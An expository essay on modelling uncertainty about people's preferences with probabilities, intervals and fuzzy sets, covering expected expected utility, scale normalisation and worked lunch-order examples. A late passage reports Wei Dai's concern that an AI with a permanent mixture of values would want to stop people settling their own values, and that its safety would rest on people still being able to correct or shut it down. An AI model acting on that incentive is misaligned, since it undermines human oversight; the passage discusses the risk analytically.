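# Representing uncertainty about human preferences: probability, intervals and fuzzy sets

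## Utility, preference and the kinds of uncertainty about what someone wants

Preference uncertainty exists when what a person wants is unknown or unsettled. Anyone who chooses for someone else faces it. A financial adviser invests for a client who has filled in one questionnaire about risk, and an AI assistant books a week's travel from two lines of text. The usual approach comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and wants together should guide choice. This approach assigns a probability to each hypothesis about what the person wants, then averages over the hypotheses. Some theorists instead keep a range of hypotheses without weighting any of them. Others grade the hypotheses with fuzzy sets, whose degrees run from 0 to 1 but do not behave like probabilities.

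### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's own ranking of one thing above another, whatever its merits. The basic relation is "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers tea to coffee if she finds tea at least as good as coffee but not the reverse, and she is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. Theorists usually add two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if she finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as cocoa, she also finds tea at least as good as cocoa.

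Whether it is safe to assume that preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and since a customer at a counter always does something, her preferences are complete by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Her preferences can then be incomplete, because she may not have made a judgement about some of the options.

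A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes a person prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, and their averages are meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

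Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern after him, found a way to measure strength of preference as well as order. Take someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam for a holiday. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she does not mind which she gets. Say this happens at 3/4. Now put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The ticket is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so, since she is indifferent, is Bangkok. That sum is an expected utility: the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability and added up. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x1 to xn with probabilities p1 to pn,

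EU(L) = p1·u(x1) + p2·u(x2) + … + pn·u(xn).

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, the same indifference puts Bangkok at 4, because 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and her ranking of lotteries doesn't change. Her preferences therefore determine a utility function only up to the choice of zero point and unit. If u represents them, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies the number by 9/5 and adds 32 but doesn't change the temperature itself. Ratios of differences also stay the same, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both utility scales.

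Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, under some utility function, if her preferences among them are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if she ranks one option between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change how she ranks them.

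The scale is specific to one person, so it gives no basis for comparing two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers might both name 3/4 as the point of indifference, even though one longs for Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. The same problem arises with two hypotheses about a single person's preferences, and anyone who averages over them needs some way to compare their scales.

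### World uncertainty and preference uncertainty

In an example by the statistician Leonard Savage, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. She knows how much she would like or dislike each result, but not whether the egg is good. This is world uncertainty, which expected utility deals with directly. In *Types of Uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) point out that Savage's way of setting up a decision doesn't guarantee that the cook knows the values too. She might be sure the egg is fresh and still not know how much a larger omelette is worth to her. They distinguish questions about what is the case from questions about what is desirable, and hold that a person can be sure of the answer to either while doubting the other.

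*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes research as divided along the same line. One field studies people such as a gardener who knows the taste, yield and price of every vegetable and has to work out how much each matters. Another studies choices whose results depend on unknown states of the world. Cailloux and Destercke treat the two as sharply separate only to keep the discussion simple, and they note that analysts can often handle both at once.

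Uncertainty about preferences is harder to separate from uncertainty about facts when the uncertain person is an adviser. Whether a guest takes sugar depends on what the guest wants, but it is also a fact about the guest, and the host can find it out much as she can find out whether it is raining. So far as preference uncertainty is ignorance of such facts, it is hard to see why it should need its own mathematics. The case for one has to rest either on how little evidence there often is about what people want, or on sources of uncertainty other than ignorance.

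### Where preference uncertainty comes from

The simplest source of uncertainty about what someone wants is ignorance. A host may not know whether her guest takes milk in his coffee, but he knows, and she can ask him. People can also be ignorant of their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gap in someone's ranking as "uniquely resolvable" when a complete ranking exists that observation or introspection could reveal.

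Asking people what they want does not always help, because they sometimes answer wrongly. A distracted diner who would rather have the duck may order the fish. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026), a study of how to learn attitudes to risk from choices between lotteries, lists three sources of inconsistency in such data. There may be noise in the evaluation of each lottery, the person may get some comparisons wrong, or the analyst may fit the answers to the wrong kind of model, which excludes the person's true preferences even though the person made no error.

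A person's own aims can also conflict. Someone commissioning a house wants it to be cheap, attractive and safe in a fire, but each design does well on a different aim. She may know what she wants for each of these and still not know which design she prefers. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish this conflict from indifference, which looks much the same to an observer. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will hit one of two groups and someone must choose which. A person choosing between sparing her mother and sparing a thousand strangers has strong reasons on both sides, but if the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she has no strong reason to spare either.

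Thinking often resolves a conflict, as when the client decides on the cheap design. A preference is indeterminate when no amount of thinking would settle it. For example, a man who may keep one thing from his late mother's flat might be unable to rank her letters against her piano because he has no ranking to reveal or discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. It distinguishes gaps in preference that a person could close in several ways from gaps she could not close at all. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps are real or only very deep ignorance.

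When people disagree, it is uncertain what the group wants, even if each member is clear about their own preferences. Suppose two friends are planning a holiday together, and one wants mountains while the other wants the sea. An assistant that treated their requests as noisy evidence about a single traveller might book a town in the foothills, which neither asked for. *Vision* (2026), a paper on software assistants that act without waiting for a command, proposes that the assistant point out the disagreement, suggest a compromise that the users can reverse, or follow a rule that the household agreed on earlier.

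Several of these sources look the same to an observer, because each can lead someone to answer a question one way on Monday and the other way on Thursday. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers commonly treat such reversals as noise without looking closely at the person's perspective. She may simply have been undecided. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a similar result for a machine that learns from a human's choices. A human who has to choose between options she cannot compare may pick at random and pick differently next time, and the machine will model her as someone who makes mistakes. Flanigan and Si similarly argue that a forced answer hides the conflict behind it.

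Some reversals are also too regular to be noise. Cailloux and Destercke report an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues on two plans for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year or a partial one for $250,000. Of the 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the plans with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 12% gave a figure implying that they preferred the complete clean-up. Slips of attention are unlikely to shift so many answers in the same direction. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people often have no clear preference to report, though someone who thinks preferences are complete could reply that one of the two procedures measures them less accurately.

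### Four sandwiches and one unknown weight

*Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. A person wants a sandwich and cares about flavour and price. Each sandwich has scores from 0 to 10 for flavour and for cheapness, where 10 means very cheap.

| Sandwich | Flavour | Cheapness | Utility, given w1 | Best when |
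|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4·w1 | w1 is below 0.5 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 10·w1 | w1 is above 0.7 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4·w1 | never |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | w1 is between 0.5 and 0.7 |

Her utility for a sandwich is w1 times its flavour score plus w2 times its cheapness score. Neither weight is negative and the two add up to 1, so the only unknown is w1. The rule that they add up to 1 also fixes a zero and a unit, since a sandwich that scores 10 on both has a utility of 10 under any weights, and one that scores 0 on both has a utility of 0. If w1 is 0.9, her utility is 9 for the duck and 7.6 for the fish.

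Suppose a man offers to fetch a colleague's lunch, and she has told him only that flavour matters somewhat more to her than price.

With a probability distribution, he states how likely w1 is to fall in any given range. If he spreads the probability evenly from 0.5 to 1, he commits himself to a chance of exactly 40% that ham is her best sandwich and 60% that duck is, and duck averages 7.5 to ham's 7. But she only said "somewhat", which gives him no more reason to choose this distribution than one that is highest at 0.5 and falls in a straight line to zero at 1. With the second, the average of w1 drops from 3/4 to 2/3, duck's average drops to 6.67, and he should buy ham.

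With an interval, he writes down only that w1 lies between 0.5 and 1. Ham and duck both remain open, and he takes no view on where in the interval the weight is, not even that the middle is likelier than the ends. Bradley and Drechsler give a parallel from world uncertainty. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair can give heads a probability of one half, while someone holding an untested coin may reasonably treat every probability as admissible. If both write "one half", that difference is lost. The weakness of an interval is that it completely rules out every value outside it. In Adam and Destercke's illustration, a user whose true w1 is 0.9 loses concentration and says she prefers fish to duck. Her answer confines w1 to 2/3 or less, and no later answer can make 0.9 possible again.

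With a fuzzy set, the colleague treats "somewhat more" as a matter of degree. He gives each value of w1 a membership degree from 0 to 1 according to how well it fits her words. He might give 0.6 a degree of 1, 0.75 a degree of 0.5 and 0.95 a degree of 0.1. The degrees need not sum to 1, and the 0.5 means that 0.75 is a middling case of "somewhat more", not that it has an even chance of being right. Possibility theory, which is closely related, grades how compatible each value is with what he has heard. Suppose the distracted user admits that she is not quite sure about the fish, and the analyst puts her certainty at 0.7. Values of w1 up to 2/3 keep a possibility of 1, and higher values, including the true value of 0.9, keep 0.3, so the analyst can still reach the true value after later answers. But the analyst had to choose the 0.7, just as the colleague had to choose the 0.5 and the 0.1.

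All he really has is one remark. With which of the three can he state what he knows about w1, and no more?

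## Averaging over possible utility functions

A probability distribution is the easiest of the three to act on. The man fetching lunch works out how good each sandwich would be under each hypothesis about his colleague, then averages, giving likelier hypotheses more weight. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, calls the resulting figure expected expected utility. If u1 to um are the utility functions she might have, and P(uk) is the probability that uk is really hers, then for an option o

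EEU(o) = P(u1)·EU(o, u1) + P(u2)·EU(o, u2) + … + P(um)·EU(o, um).

The word "expected" appears twice because EU averages over what might happen and the outer sum averages over what she might want. Critics complain that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, that it hides how uncertain the adviser was, and that he often has no grounds for the probabilities he uses.

### How the average works, and the case for it

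Suppose two workmates have told the man about his colleague. One thinks she cares almost entirely about flavour, which would make her weights 0.9 for flavour and 0.1 for cheapness. The other thinks she cares almost entirely about cheapness, which would make them 0.1 and 0.9. He finds both opinions equally believable.

| Sandwich | Utility if she wants flavour | Utility if she counts pennies | Average |
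|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5.4 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Duck | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Fish | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Cheese and ham tie. Now suppose there is also uncertainty about the world, because one time in five the shop has run out of duck and hands over ham. An order for duck then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6 if she wants flavour and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2 if she cares about price, and these average 5.4. The man could have calculated this directly from the averages in the last column, as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. This shortcut always works because expected utility is linear in the utilities, as Boutilier notes in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*.

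For a single choice, an adviser can average the possible utility functions and treat the result as the client's own. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses this approach in a program that advises pregnant women about tests for Down's syndrome. The program keeps a probability distribution over each patient's utility function, but it needs only the mean utility of each outcome to find the best plan.

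Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, argues that anyone who accepts the usual axioms of expected utility has already accepted averaging over possible utility functions. Under each hypothesis about a person's preferences, the axioms give her a utility function. Houlding then treats the utilities as prizes in a further gamble, where the prize depends on which hypothesis is true. If her preferences among these gambles obey the same axioms, they can also be represented by a utility function. And if a unit of utility is worth the same to her whichever hypothesis is true, the value of each prize is its utility, so the value of the gamble is the probability-weighted average of those utilities.

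Houlding considers someone who is unsure of her own tastes, such as a shopper who has never eaten a banana. An adviser needs the further premise that he ought to choose as his client would if she shared his uncertainty. This premise seems reasonable when he is choosing a sandwich for her, but the condition about units is harder to meet.

### The scale of each hypothesis

The arbitrary zero of each utility function does no harm here, because adding a constant to one of them changes every sandwich's average by the same amount. The unit does matter. The man could divide each utility function by its weight on cheapness, so that one point of cheapness is always worth 1, and her ranking under each hypothesis would be unchanged. He could also rescale each function so that its worst sandwich scores 0 and its best scores 1, or so that the four scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance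 is the average squared distance from the mean).

| Sandwich | Weights sum to 1 | Cheapness weight is 1 | From 0 to 1 | Variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 7 | 31.8 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| Duck | 5 | 45.6 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Fish | 6 | 40.4 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Ham | 7 | 38.9 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Duck comes last in the first column and first in the second. When the weights sum to 1, duck wins only if the man is more than 75% sure that she wants flavour. When the weight on cheapness is 1, duck wins if he is more than 25% sure. The choice of unit can therefore affect the decision as much as a large body of evidence.

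People who work on these problems use different scales. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two, one in which the weights sum to 1 and one in which their squares do. Either scale works for learning one person's weights, because a close estimate on one converts into a close estimate on the other. But averaging over possible weights can favour different options on the two scales. Say there is a 45% chance that the colleague cares only about flavour and a 55% chance that she weighs flavour and price equally. Duck beats ham by 7.25 to 7 if the weights sum to 1, but ham beats duck by 8.59 to 8.39 if their squares do.

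Boutilier used the axioms to work out when the average makes sense. Houlding reports the resulting condition, which Boutilier calls extremum equivalence: all hypotheses must agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and on the number each of those two gets. The justification comes from the gambles that define utility. A perfect sandwich, scoring 10 for both flavour and cheapness, ranks top under any weights, and a worthless one, scoring 0 for both, ranks bottom. If she wants flavour, duck is as good to her as a 90% chance of the perfect sandwich and a 10% chance of the worthless one. If she wants to save money, it is only as good as a 10% chance of the perfect one. Buying duck without knowing which is true is therefore like giving her a 50% chance of the perfect sandwich. By the same calculation, fish gives her 60%, and cheese and ham give her 70%. These are the averages in the first column,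 divided by 10.

The four real sandwiches do not meet this condition, since duck is best under one hypothesis and worst under the other. The calculation worked only because it included two sandwiches that nobody sells. Houlding considers the condition unreasonable for many decisions, because often the only question is whether someone prefers apples to bananas or the reverse.

He also shows that Boutilier's condition is not necessary. The person can compare combinations of an outcome and a hypothesis about her preferences, rather than outcomes alone. The best combination gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Every other combination gets a utility equal to the chance of the best combination that would make a gamble between those two just as good to her. In Houlding's example, a patient has to choose a treatment, and each result has a score from 0 to 1 for mild side effects and another for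 quick recovery. She might care only about recovery, or she might care about both equally. She judges that if she turned out to care about both, a perfect result would be as good as a 70% chance of the best combination, and the worst result would be as good as a 20% chance. Her utilities therefore run from 0.2 to 0.7 under that hypothesis and from 0 to 1 under the other. If the hypotheses are equally likely, recovery counts five times as much as side effects. It would count three times as much if her utilities ran from 0 to 1 under both hypotheses, as Boutilier's condition requires.

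Both hypotheses in this example have the same best and worst results, but that is not enough to justify the average either. Averaging also requires a judgement that the difference between those results matters equally whichever hypothesis is true. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes this judgement implicitly when it puts all utilities between 0 and 1 "for convenience".

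Houlding acknowledges that his method requires the patient to rank gambles that nobody could ever play, because she cannot choose which preferences to have. He also notes that if she could rank them all, she would hardly be uncertain about her preferences any more, which would remove most of the reason for using the method. As an alternative, he mentions leaving some of these comparisons unmade, which leads to intervals of utility and sometimes to no complete ranking of the options.

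Other rules fix the scale from the utility functions alone. Philosophers have studied them most closely for choices under moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which ethical theory is right and each theory has its own units. Range normalisation gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Amartya Sen objected that this only looks fair, and that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and making the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively prefer giving every theory's utilities the same variance, and argue that this does most to give each theory "equal say".

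The result depends on which options the rule is applied to. Suppose the shop also sells a stale roll that scores 0 for flavour and 2 for cheapness. Nobody would buy it, but it widens the range of scores under the flavour hypothesis, and under range normalisation cheese now beats ham by 0.80 to 0.78. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any rule of this kind, if applied afresh to each menu, can also produce cyclic choices. When a menu has only two options, the gap between them is the same size under every hypothesis that ranks one above the other, so the average becomes a vote. Three equally likely hypotheses might give the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Offered two options at a time, the person would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. To avoid this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would fix the scale once, across all the menus the person might face, weighting each menu by how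 likely she is to face it.

Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three philosophers and, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, came to respect the range rule more. Listing an option twice changes the variance but not the range. So does splitting one situation into two that differ only in a detail irrelevant to every theory, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal.

A more basic difficulty with applying equal say to preference uncertainty is that it is a principle for people with competing claims. The man's hypotheses are rival guesses about one woman, and she isn't treated unfairly if a false guess has little influence. He needs to know how much she stands to gain or lose if each guess is true. Suppose one hypothesis is that she barely minds what she eats, but likes cheese a hundredth of a point more than the rest. Range normalisation and variance normalisation both scale up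 that difference until it counts as much as a strong preference for duck under another hypothesis. But if the hypothesis were that she doesn't mind at all, it would have no influence.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed making a dollar worth the same under every hypothesis. He thought this was a sane way to learn a person's values but a poor way to handle moral uncertainty. It at least uses something observable, what people will pay. But the second column of the table does much the same with points of cheapness instead of dollars, and the hypothesis in which money matters least to her gets by far the largest numbers. Christiano warned of pathological results for theories in which dollars hardly matter, and suggested using a broad basket of resources instead.

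The man could avoid the problem by choosing whatever is most likely to be her favourite. He would then pick duck or cheese, which each have a 50% chance of being her favourite, and never ham, although ham is quite good under both hypotheses. To take that into account, he has to compare how much she would lose under each hypothesis, which requires a common scale. Minimax regret needs one too, because it also compares losses across hypotheses. The complaint about scale is sound, but it shows that an adviser needs evidence about how much is at stake under each hypothesis, as well as the probabilities of the hypotheses.

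### What the average leaves out

If the man were certain that his colleague's weights were 0.5 and 0.5, the four sandwiches would score 7, 5, 6 and 7, the same as the averages he got from the two workmates. So he would make the same choice when he knows what she wants as when he has no idea whether she would love the duck or resent it.

The averages are the same, but the distributions are not, and the difference shows as soon as he can find something out. If he learns which workmate is right, he will buy duck for a utility of 9 or cheese for a utility of 8.6. These average 8.8, and without asking he can get only 7, so the answer is worth 1.8 to him. If he is already certain of her weights, asking is worth nothing. In general the value of an answer is

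(the average, over possible answers, of the best EEU he could get after hearing it) − (the best EEU he can get now).

It is never negative, so long as asking is free.

Chajewska and colleagues use this figure to choose the questions their program asks. A typical question asks a woman to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program picks the question whose answer it expects to improve its advice most, and stops when the expected loss of utility from advising her now falls below a set threshold. They tested it on the utility functions of 51 women, learning the distribution from four fifths of them and testing on the rest. The decision has 108 possible outcomes, but with a looser threshold the program asked only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the age it assumed for the mother. Its advice then fell short of the best plan by an average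 of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tighter threshold it asked 5.9 to 9 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The largest single loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the tighter one, so a few women did much worse than average.

The distribution can affect a choice even when nobody asks a question, because people learn about their tastes from what they try. In Houlding's example, a shopper gets 1 unit of utility from an apple and either 0 or 2 from a banana. She is 90% sure that she will dislike bananas, and she will know after one bite. If she is buying a single lunch, she should take the apple. If she is buying ten, she should try the banana first. This gives her 10.1 units on average, compared with 10 from ten apples, because she can have a banana every day if she likes it. Someone who was certain that a banana was worth 0.2 would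 have the same average utility function but would never try one.

Someone unsure of her preferences has a reason to delay an irreversible choice. In another of Houlding's examples, a manager does not yet know how much an unreliable machine will bother her. If she treats her average preferences as settled, she should replace it at once, for a loss of 1.5 units. If she keeps it for one period and then decides, her expected loss is 1.42. Houlding adds that the prospect of learning should change her choice today only if that choice affects what she learns, a condition that Cyert and DeGroot, who introduced this theory, had missed.

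Learning about preferences can also be worthless without learning about the world. Suppose a woman must choose between two closed boxes, one of chocolates and one of nuts. She does not know which box is which, and she thinks she is equally likely to prefer either food. Her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Opening the boxes without learning her taste is worth nothing, as Houlding's calculation for this kind of case shows. Learning her taste while the boxes stay shut is also worth nothing, but doing both is worth 0.5.

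An adviser loses all of this if he averages the utility functions and discards the distribution. If he keeps the distribution, the objection applies only to a one-off choice where he can't ask questions and has nothing to learn. Even then, someone might want him to buy the ham, which scores 7 whoever is right, and avoid the cheese, which might score 5.4. Whether he should depends on how the scale was set. If his colleague had set it by ranking gambles over outcomes and hypotheses, as Houlding's patient did, the numbers would already include her dislike of this variation in scores, so it shouldn't be counted again. If he only made the weights sum to 1, he hasn't measured that dislike.

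Averaging over utility functions means averaging each option's utilities, not the options themselves, though people sometimes accuse it of the cruder error of splitting the difference. Suppose a host remembers that her guest takes either no sugar in his tea or four spoons. If she averages the options, she will put in two, which is how the assistant chose a town in the foothills for the two friends. If she averages utilities, she scores each cup under each hypothesis. No sugar and four spoons each score 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so each averages 5. If he would hate two spoons either way, and they score 2 under both hypotheses, she shouldn't serve them. If he wouldn't much mind, and they score 6 under both, she should.

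### Probabilities without evidence

The man gave each workmate a probability of one half because he had no reason to believe one over the other. The right choice is less obvious when nobody has supplied a list of hypotheses. In the conference talk *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, Destercke considers a traveller to Brussels who weighs two criteria, such as cost and comfort. The analyst allows six values for the first weight: 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. He knows nothing about which is correct, so he gives them equal probability, and the chance that the weight is above 0.55 is 3/6. If he then adds 0.5 to the list, the chance drops to 3/7, although he has learned nothing about the traveller. Destercke calls this "spontaneous generation of knowledge".

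The extra value does not change any averages here, because the mean weight was already 0.5. But a similar choice can change the lunch order. Suppose the man knows only that his colleague cares between one and five times as much about flavour as about price. He could spread his probability evenly over her flavour weight, which then lies between 1/2 and 5/6 and averages 0.67. Ham wins with an average of 7 to duck's 6.67. Or he could spread it evenly over the ratio, from 1 to 5. The flavour weight then averages 0.725, and duck wins with 7.25. Both distributions are uniform, and he has no reason to prefer one to the other.

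A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities and updates them on evidence, can answer that a uniform distribution expresses a definite opinion rather than ignorance, and that Destercke's analyst changed his opinion when he changed the list. On this view, the problem is the uniform distribution, not probability in general. But this answer does not help the man with his lunch order, because he still has to start from some distribution.

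The prior distribution over utility functions can come from other people. Chajewska and colleagues took theirs from women who had already faced the same decision, and it seems to have worked well. At first, the program usually overestimated how much utility its advice would lose, so it tended not to stop asking questions too early. Its estimate came closer to the true loss as it received more answers. But with data from only 51 women, Chajewska and colleagues had to assume that a woman's utilities for different outcomes were unrelated and did not change with age. The method also assumes that the new patient resembles the earlier ones. Someone advising on an unusual choice, or for an unusual client, may have no such group to learn from.

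An analyst who can't decide between several distributions can use a hierarchical model, which puts probabilities on the distributions as well. This is very useful when he has data on many people, because he can then fit the upper level to how tastes vary across the population. It helps much less with one remark from one person. When the colleague said only "somewhat more", the man could not choose between a flat distribution and a sloping one. Duck wins if he gives the flat one a probability above 40%, and ham wins if he gives it less, but he can't justify that probability either. Destercke lists hierarchical models among the ways to "patch" a language of uncertainty while mostly keeping it.

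The man can also do a sensitivity analysis, running the calculation with every distribution he finds reasonable to see whether the answer changes. Often it doesn't, and then his arbitrary choice of distribution doesn't matter. If his colleague had said that flavour was nearly everything to her, he would buy duck under any distribution that kept her flavour weight above 0.7. But she said flavour mattered "somewhat", and he finds that ham is better under some distributions and duck under others, which is a good reason to ring her. If she doesn't answer, he has a set of distributions with no probabilities to put on them, so he cannot choose a sandwich by averaging over them.

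## Preferences that are unsettled, not just unknown

The man fetching lunch assumes that his colleague gives flavour some definite weight, which she could tell him if she answered her phone. The man who may keep one thing from his late mother's flat could be in a different position. If nothing in his attitudes ranks her letters against her piano, his sister, who has to choose for him, has nothing to find out. One argument holds that she then has no use for probabilities:

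1. A probability measures doubt about whether something is true.
2. For some pairs of options, there is no truth about which one a person prefers.
3. So no probability describes that person's preference between them.

This would be a problem for expected expected utility, which cannot do without such probabilities.

### What the probability would be about

Suppose the sister says there is a 60% chance that he prefers the letters. Bayesians often explain this as meaning that she would pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if he prefers the letters. But if there is no truth about what he prefers, nobody can say whether the ticket has won. She could sensibly bet on which of the two he would pick up if he had to, but that bet would be about his behaviour, and he might pick one up without preferring it.

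"Probability" can also mean a frequency. If he reached for the letters on six afternoons out of ten, 60% would correctly describe his behaviour, but it would not follow that he has a definite preference that is 60% likely to be for the letters. So the premise about probability holds for the probabilities that expected expected utility needs.

A Bayesian can reply better by treating "unsettled" as one more hypothesis. The sister might think it 30% likely that he prefers the letters, 20% likely that he prefers the piano and 50% likely that he has no settled preference. Each hypothesis is true or false, so she can give it a probability. This limits the argument, because an adviser is often unsure whether a preference is settled, and probability suits that doubt well. But to calculate an average she needs a utility for each option under every hypothesis, and the hypothesis that he has no settled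 preference doesn't specify one.

### A hundred simulated introductions

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a case in which an AI system has all the relevant information about a person and still can't determine what she prefers. She has never thought about population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The system runs a hundred reasonable simulations in which someone introduces her to the subject, with slight changes in the presentation, and asks for her opinion. In 45 of them she endorses total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. In 15 she endorses average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. In the other 40 she endorses a compromise. Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing more to learn about her potential opinions.

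If someone picks one of the hundred introductions at random, there is a 45% chance that it will make her a total utilitarian, but this does not mean there is a 45% chance that she already is one.

Armstrong gives several ways of turning these results into something the system can act on. It could round them to the most common answer, total utilitarianism. It could normalise the three utility functions and add them with weights of 45, 15 and 40. It could give all three equal weight, so that no major view counts for too little. Or it could keep the unequal weights but use a smooth minimum, which pulls the combined score towards the lowest of the three. Four invented plans show how much can depend on this choice:

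| Plan | Total | Average | Compromise | Weights 45-15-40 | Equal weights | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column is a smooth minimum of the scores t, a and c, calculated as −(1/10)·ln(0.45·e^(−10t) + 0.15·e^(−10a) + 0.4·e^(−10c)), which is one of several possible formulas. Rounding selects plan A, the unequal weights select B, equal weights select C and the smooth minimum selects D. Armstrong regards all of these methods as valid, since nobody has defined how to resolve such a case.

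The column for the unequal weights contains the same figures that expected expected utility would give if 45%, 15% and 40% were probabilities. The difference matters when the system considers asking questions, because she has no true theory for it to learn. If it treated the weights as probabilities, it would expect to score 1 after learning which theory was hers and 0.70 without learning it, so it would value the answer at 0.30. It could get an answer by introducing her to the subject, but the answer would depend on which introduction it chose.

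Armstrong uses the case to separate uncertainty from what he calls fuzziness, though he does not use fuzzy sets. More knowledge can remove uncertainty, which is ignorance about the world, but not fuzziness, which is a way of handling an ambiguous preference. He counts fuzziness among a wider group of "extrapolation choices", the decisions someone must make to get from a few examples to a complete set of preferences. He compares these to training a program to recognise dogs from labelled photographs. The engineers decide how tightly to draw the boundary around the examples, whether to leave doubtful pictures doubtful, and how to guard against a biased sample. The last decision has little to do with fuzziness. Armstrong thinks real people are closer to the dog case than to the hundred simulations, because they start with partial preferences and scattered examples, not with weights on finished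 theories.

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether the fuzziness would ever be resolved. If not, he argued, a powerful AI could waste astronomical amounts of resources on values that people might have but don't. Armstrong answered that it would never be fully resolved, and that he would accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster. An AI that maximises a single measure of human values will push hardest wherever the measure is wrong. He added that the loss is smaller if each extra unit of resources adds less value than the last. If an AI divides its resources 45-15-40 and only the first share turns out to be worth anything, it achieves 45% of the possible value when value is proportional to resources, and 67% when value grows with their square root.

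Dai also pointed out that an AI with a permanent mixture of values would have a reason to stop people from settling their own values, since those would then differ from its mixture. It would be safe only if people could still correct it or shut it down, and its safety would then come mostly from that ability. Armstrong described his approach as a fallback in case other attempts to work out people's actual values only partly succeeded.

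Dai's complaint about waste assumes that people have real values for the AI to miss. The person in Armstrong's example has none on this subject, so the complaint does not directly apply. But she may form a view later, and if the AI had already committed its resources to the mixture, it would have wasted part of them according to that view. An adviser therefore has a reason to keep options open for an undecided client, even when she has no preference yet to discover.

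### The small-improvement argument

Armstrong stipulates that the person's view is open. The best-known argument that real preferences can be unsettled is the small-improvement argument. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, report that philosophers now apply it mainly to value, but that theorists have discussed a version for preferences since the 1950s. The man in his mother's flat, for example, does not prefer the letters to the piano, or the piano to the letters. He prefers the letters with £10 to the letters alone, but he does not prefer the letters with £10 to the piano. If he had been indifferent between the letters and the piano, any improvement to the letters would have made him prefer them. So he was not indifferent, and none of the three relations that a utility function allows holds between the letters and the piano.

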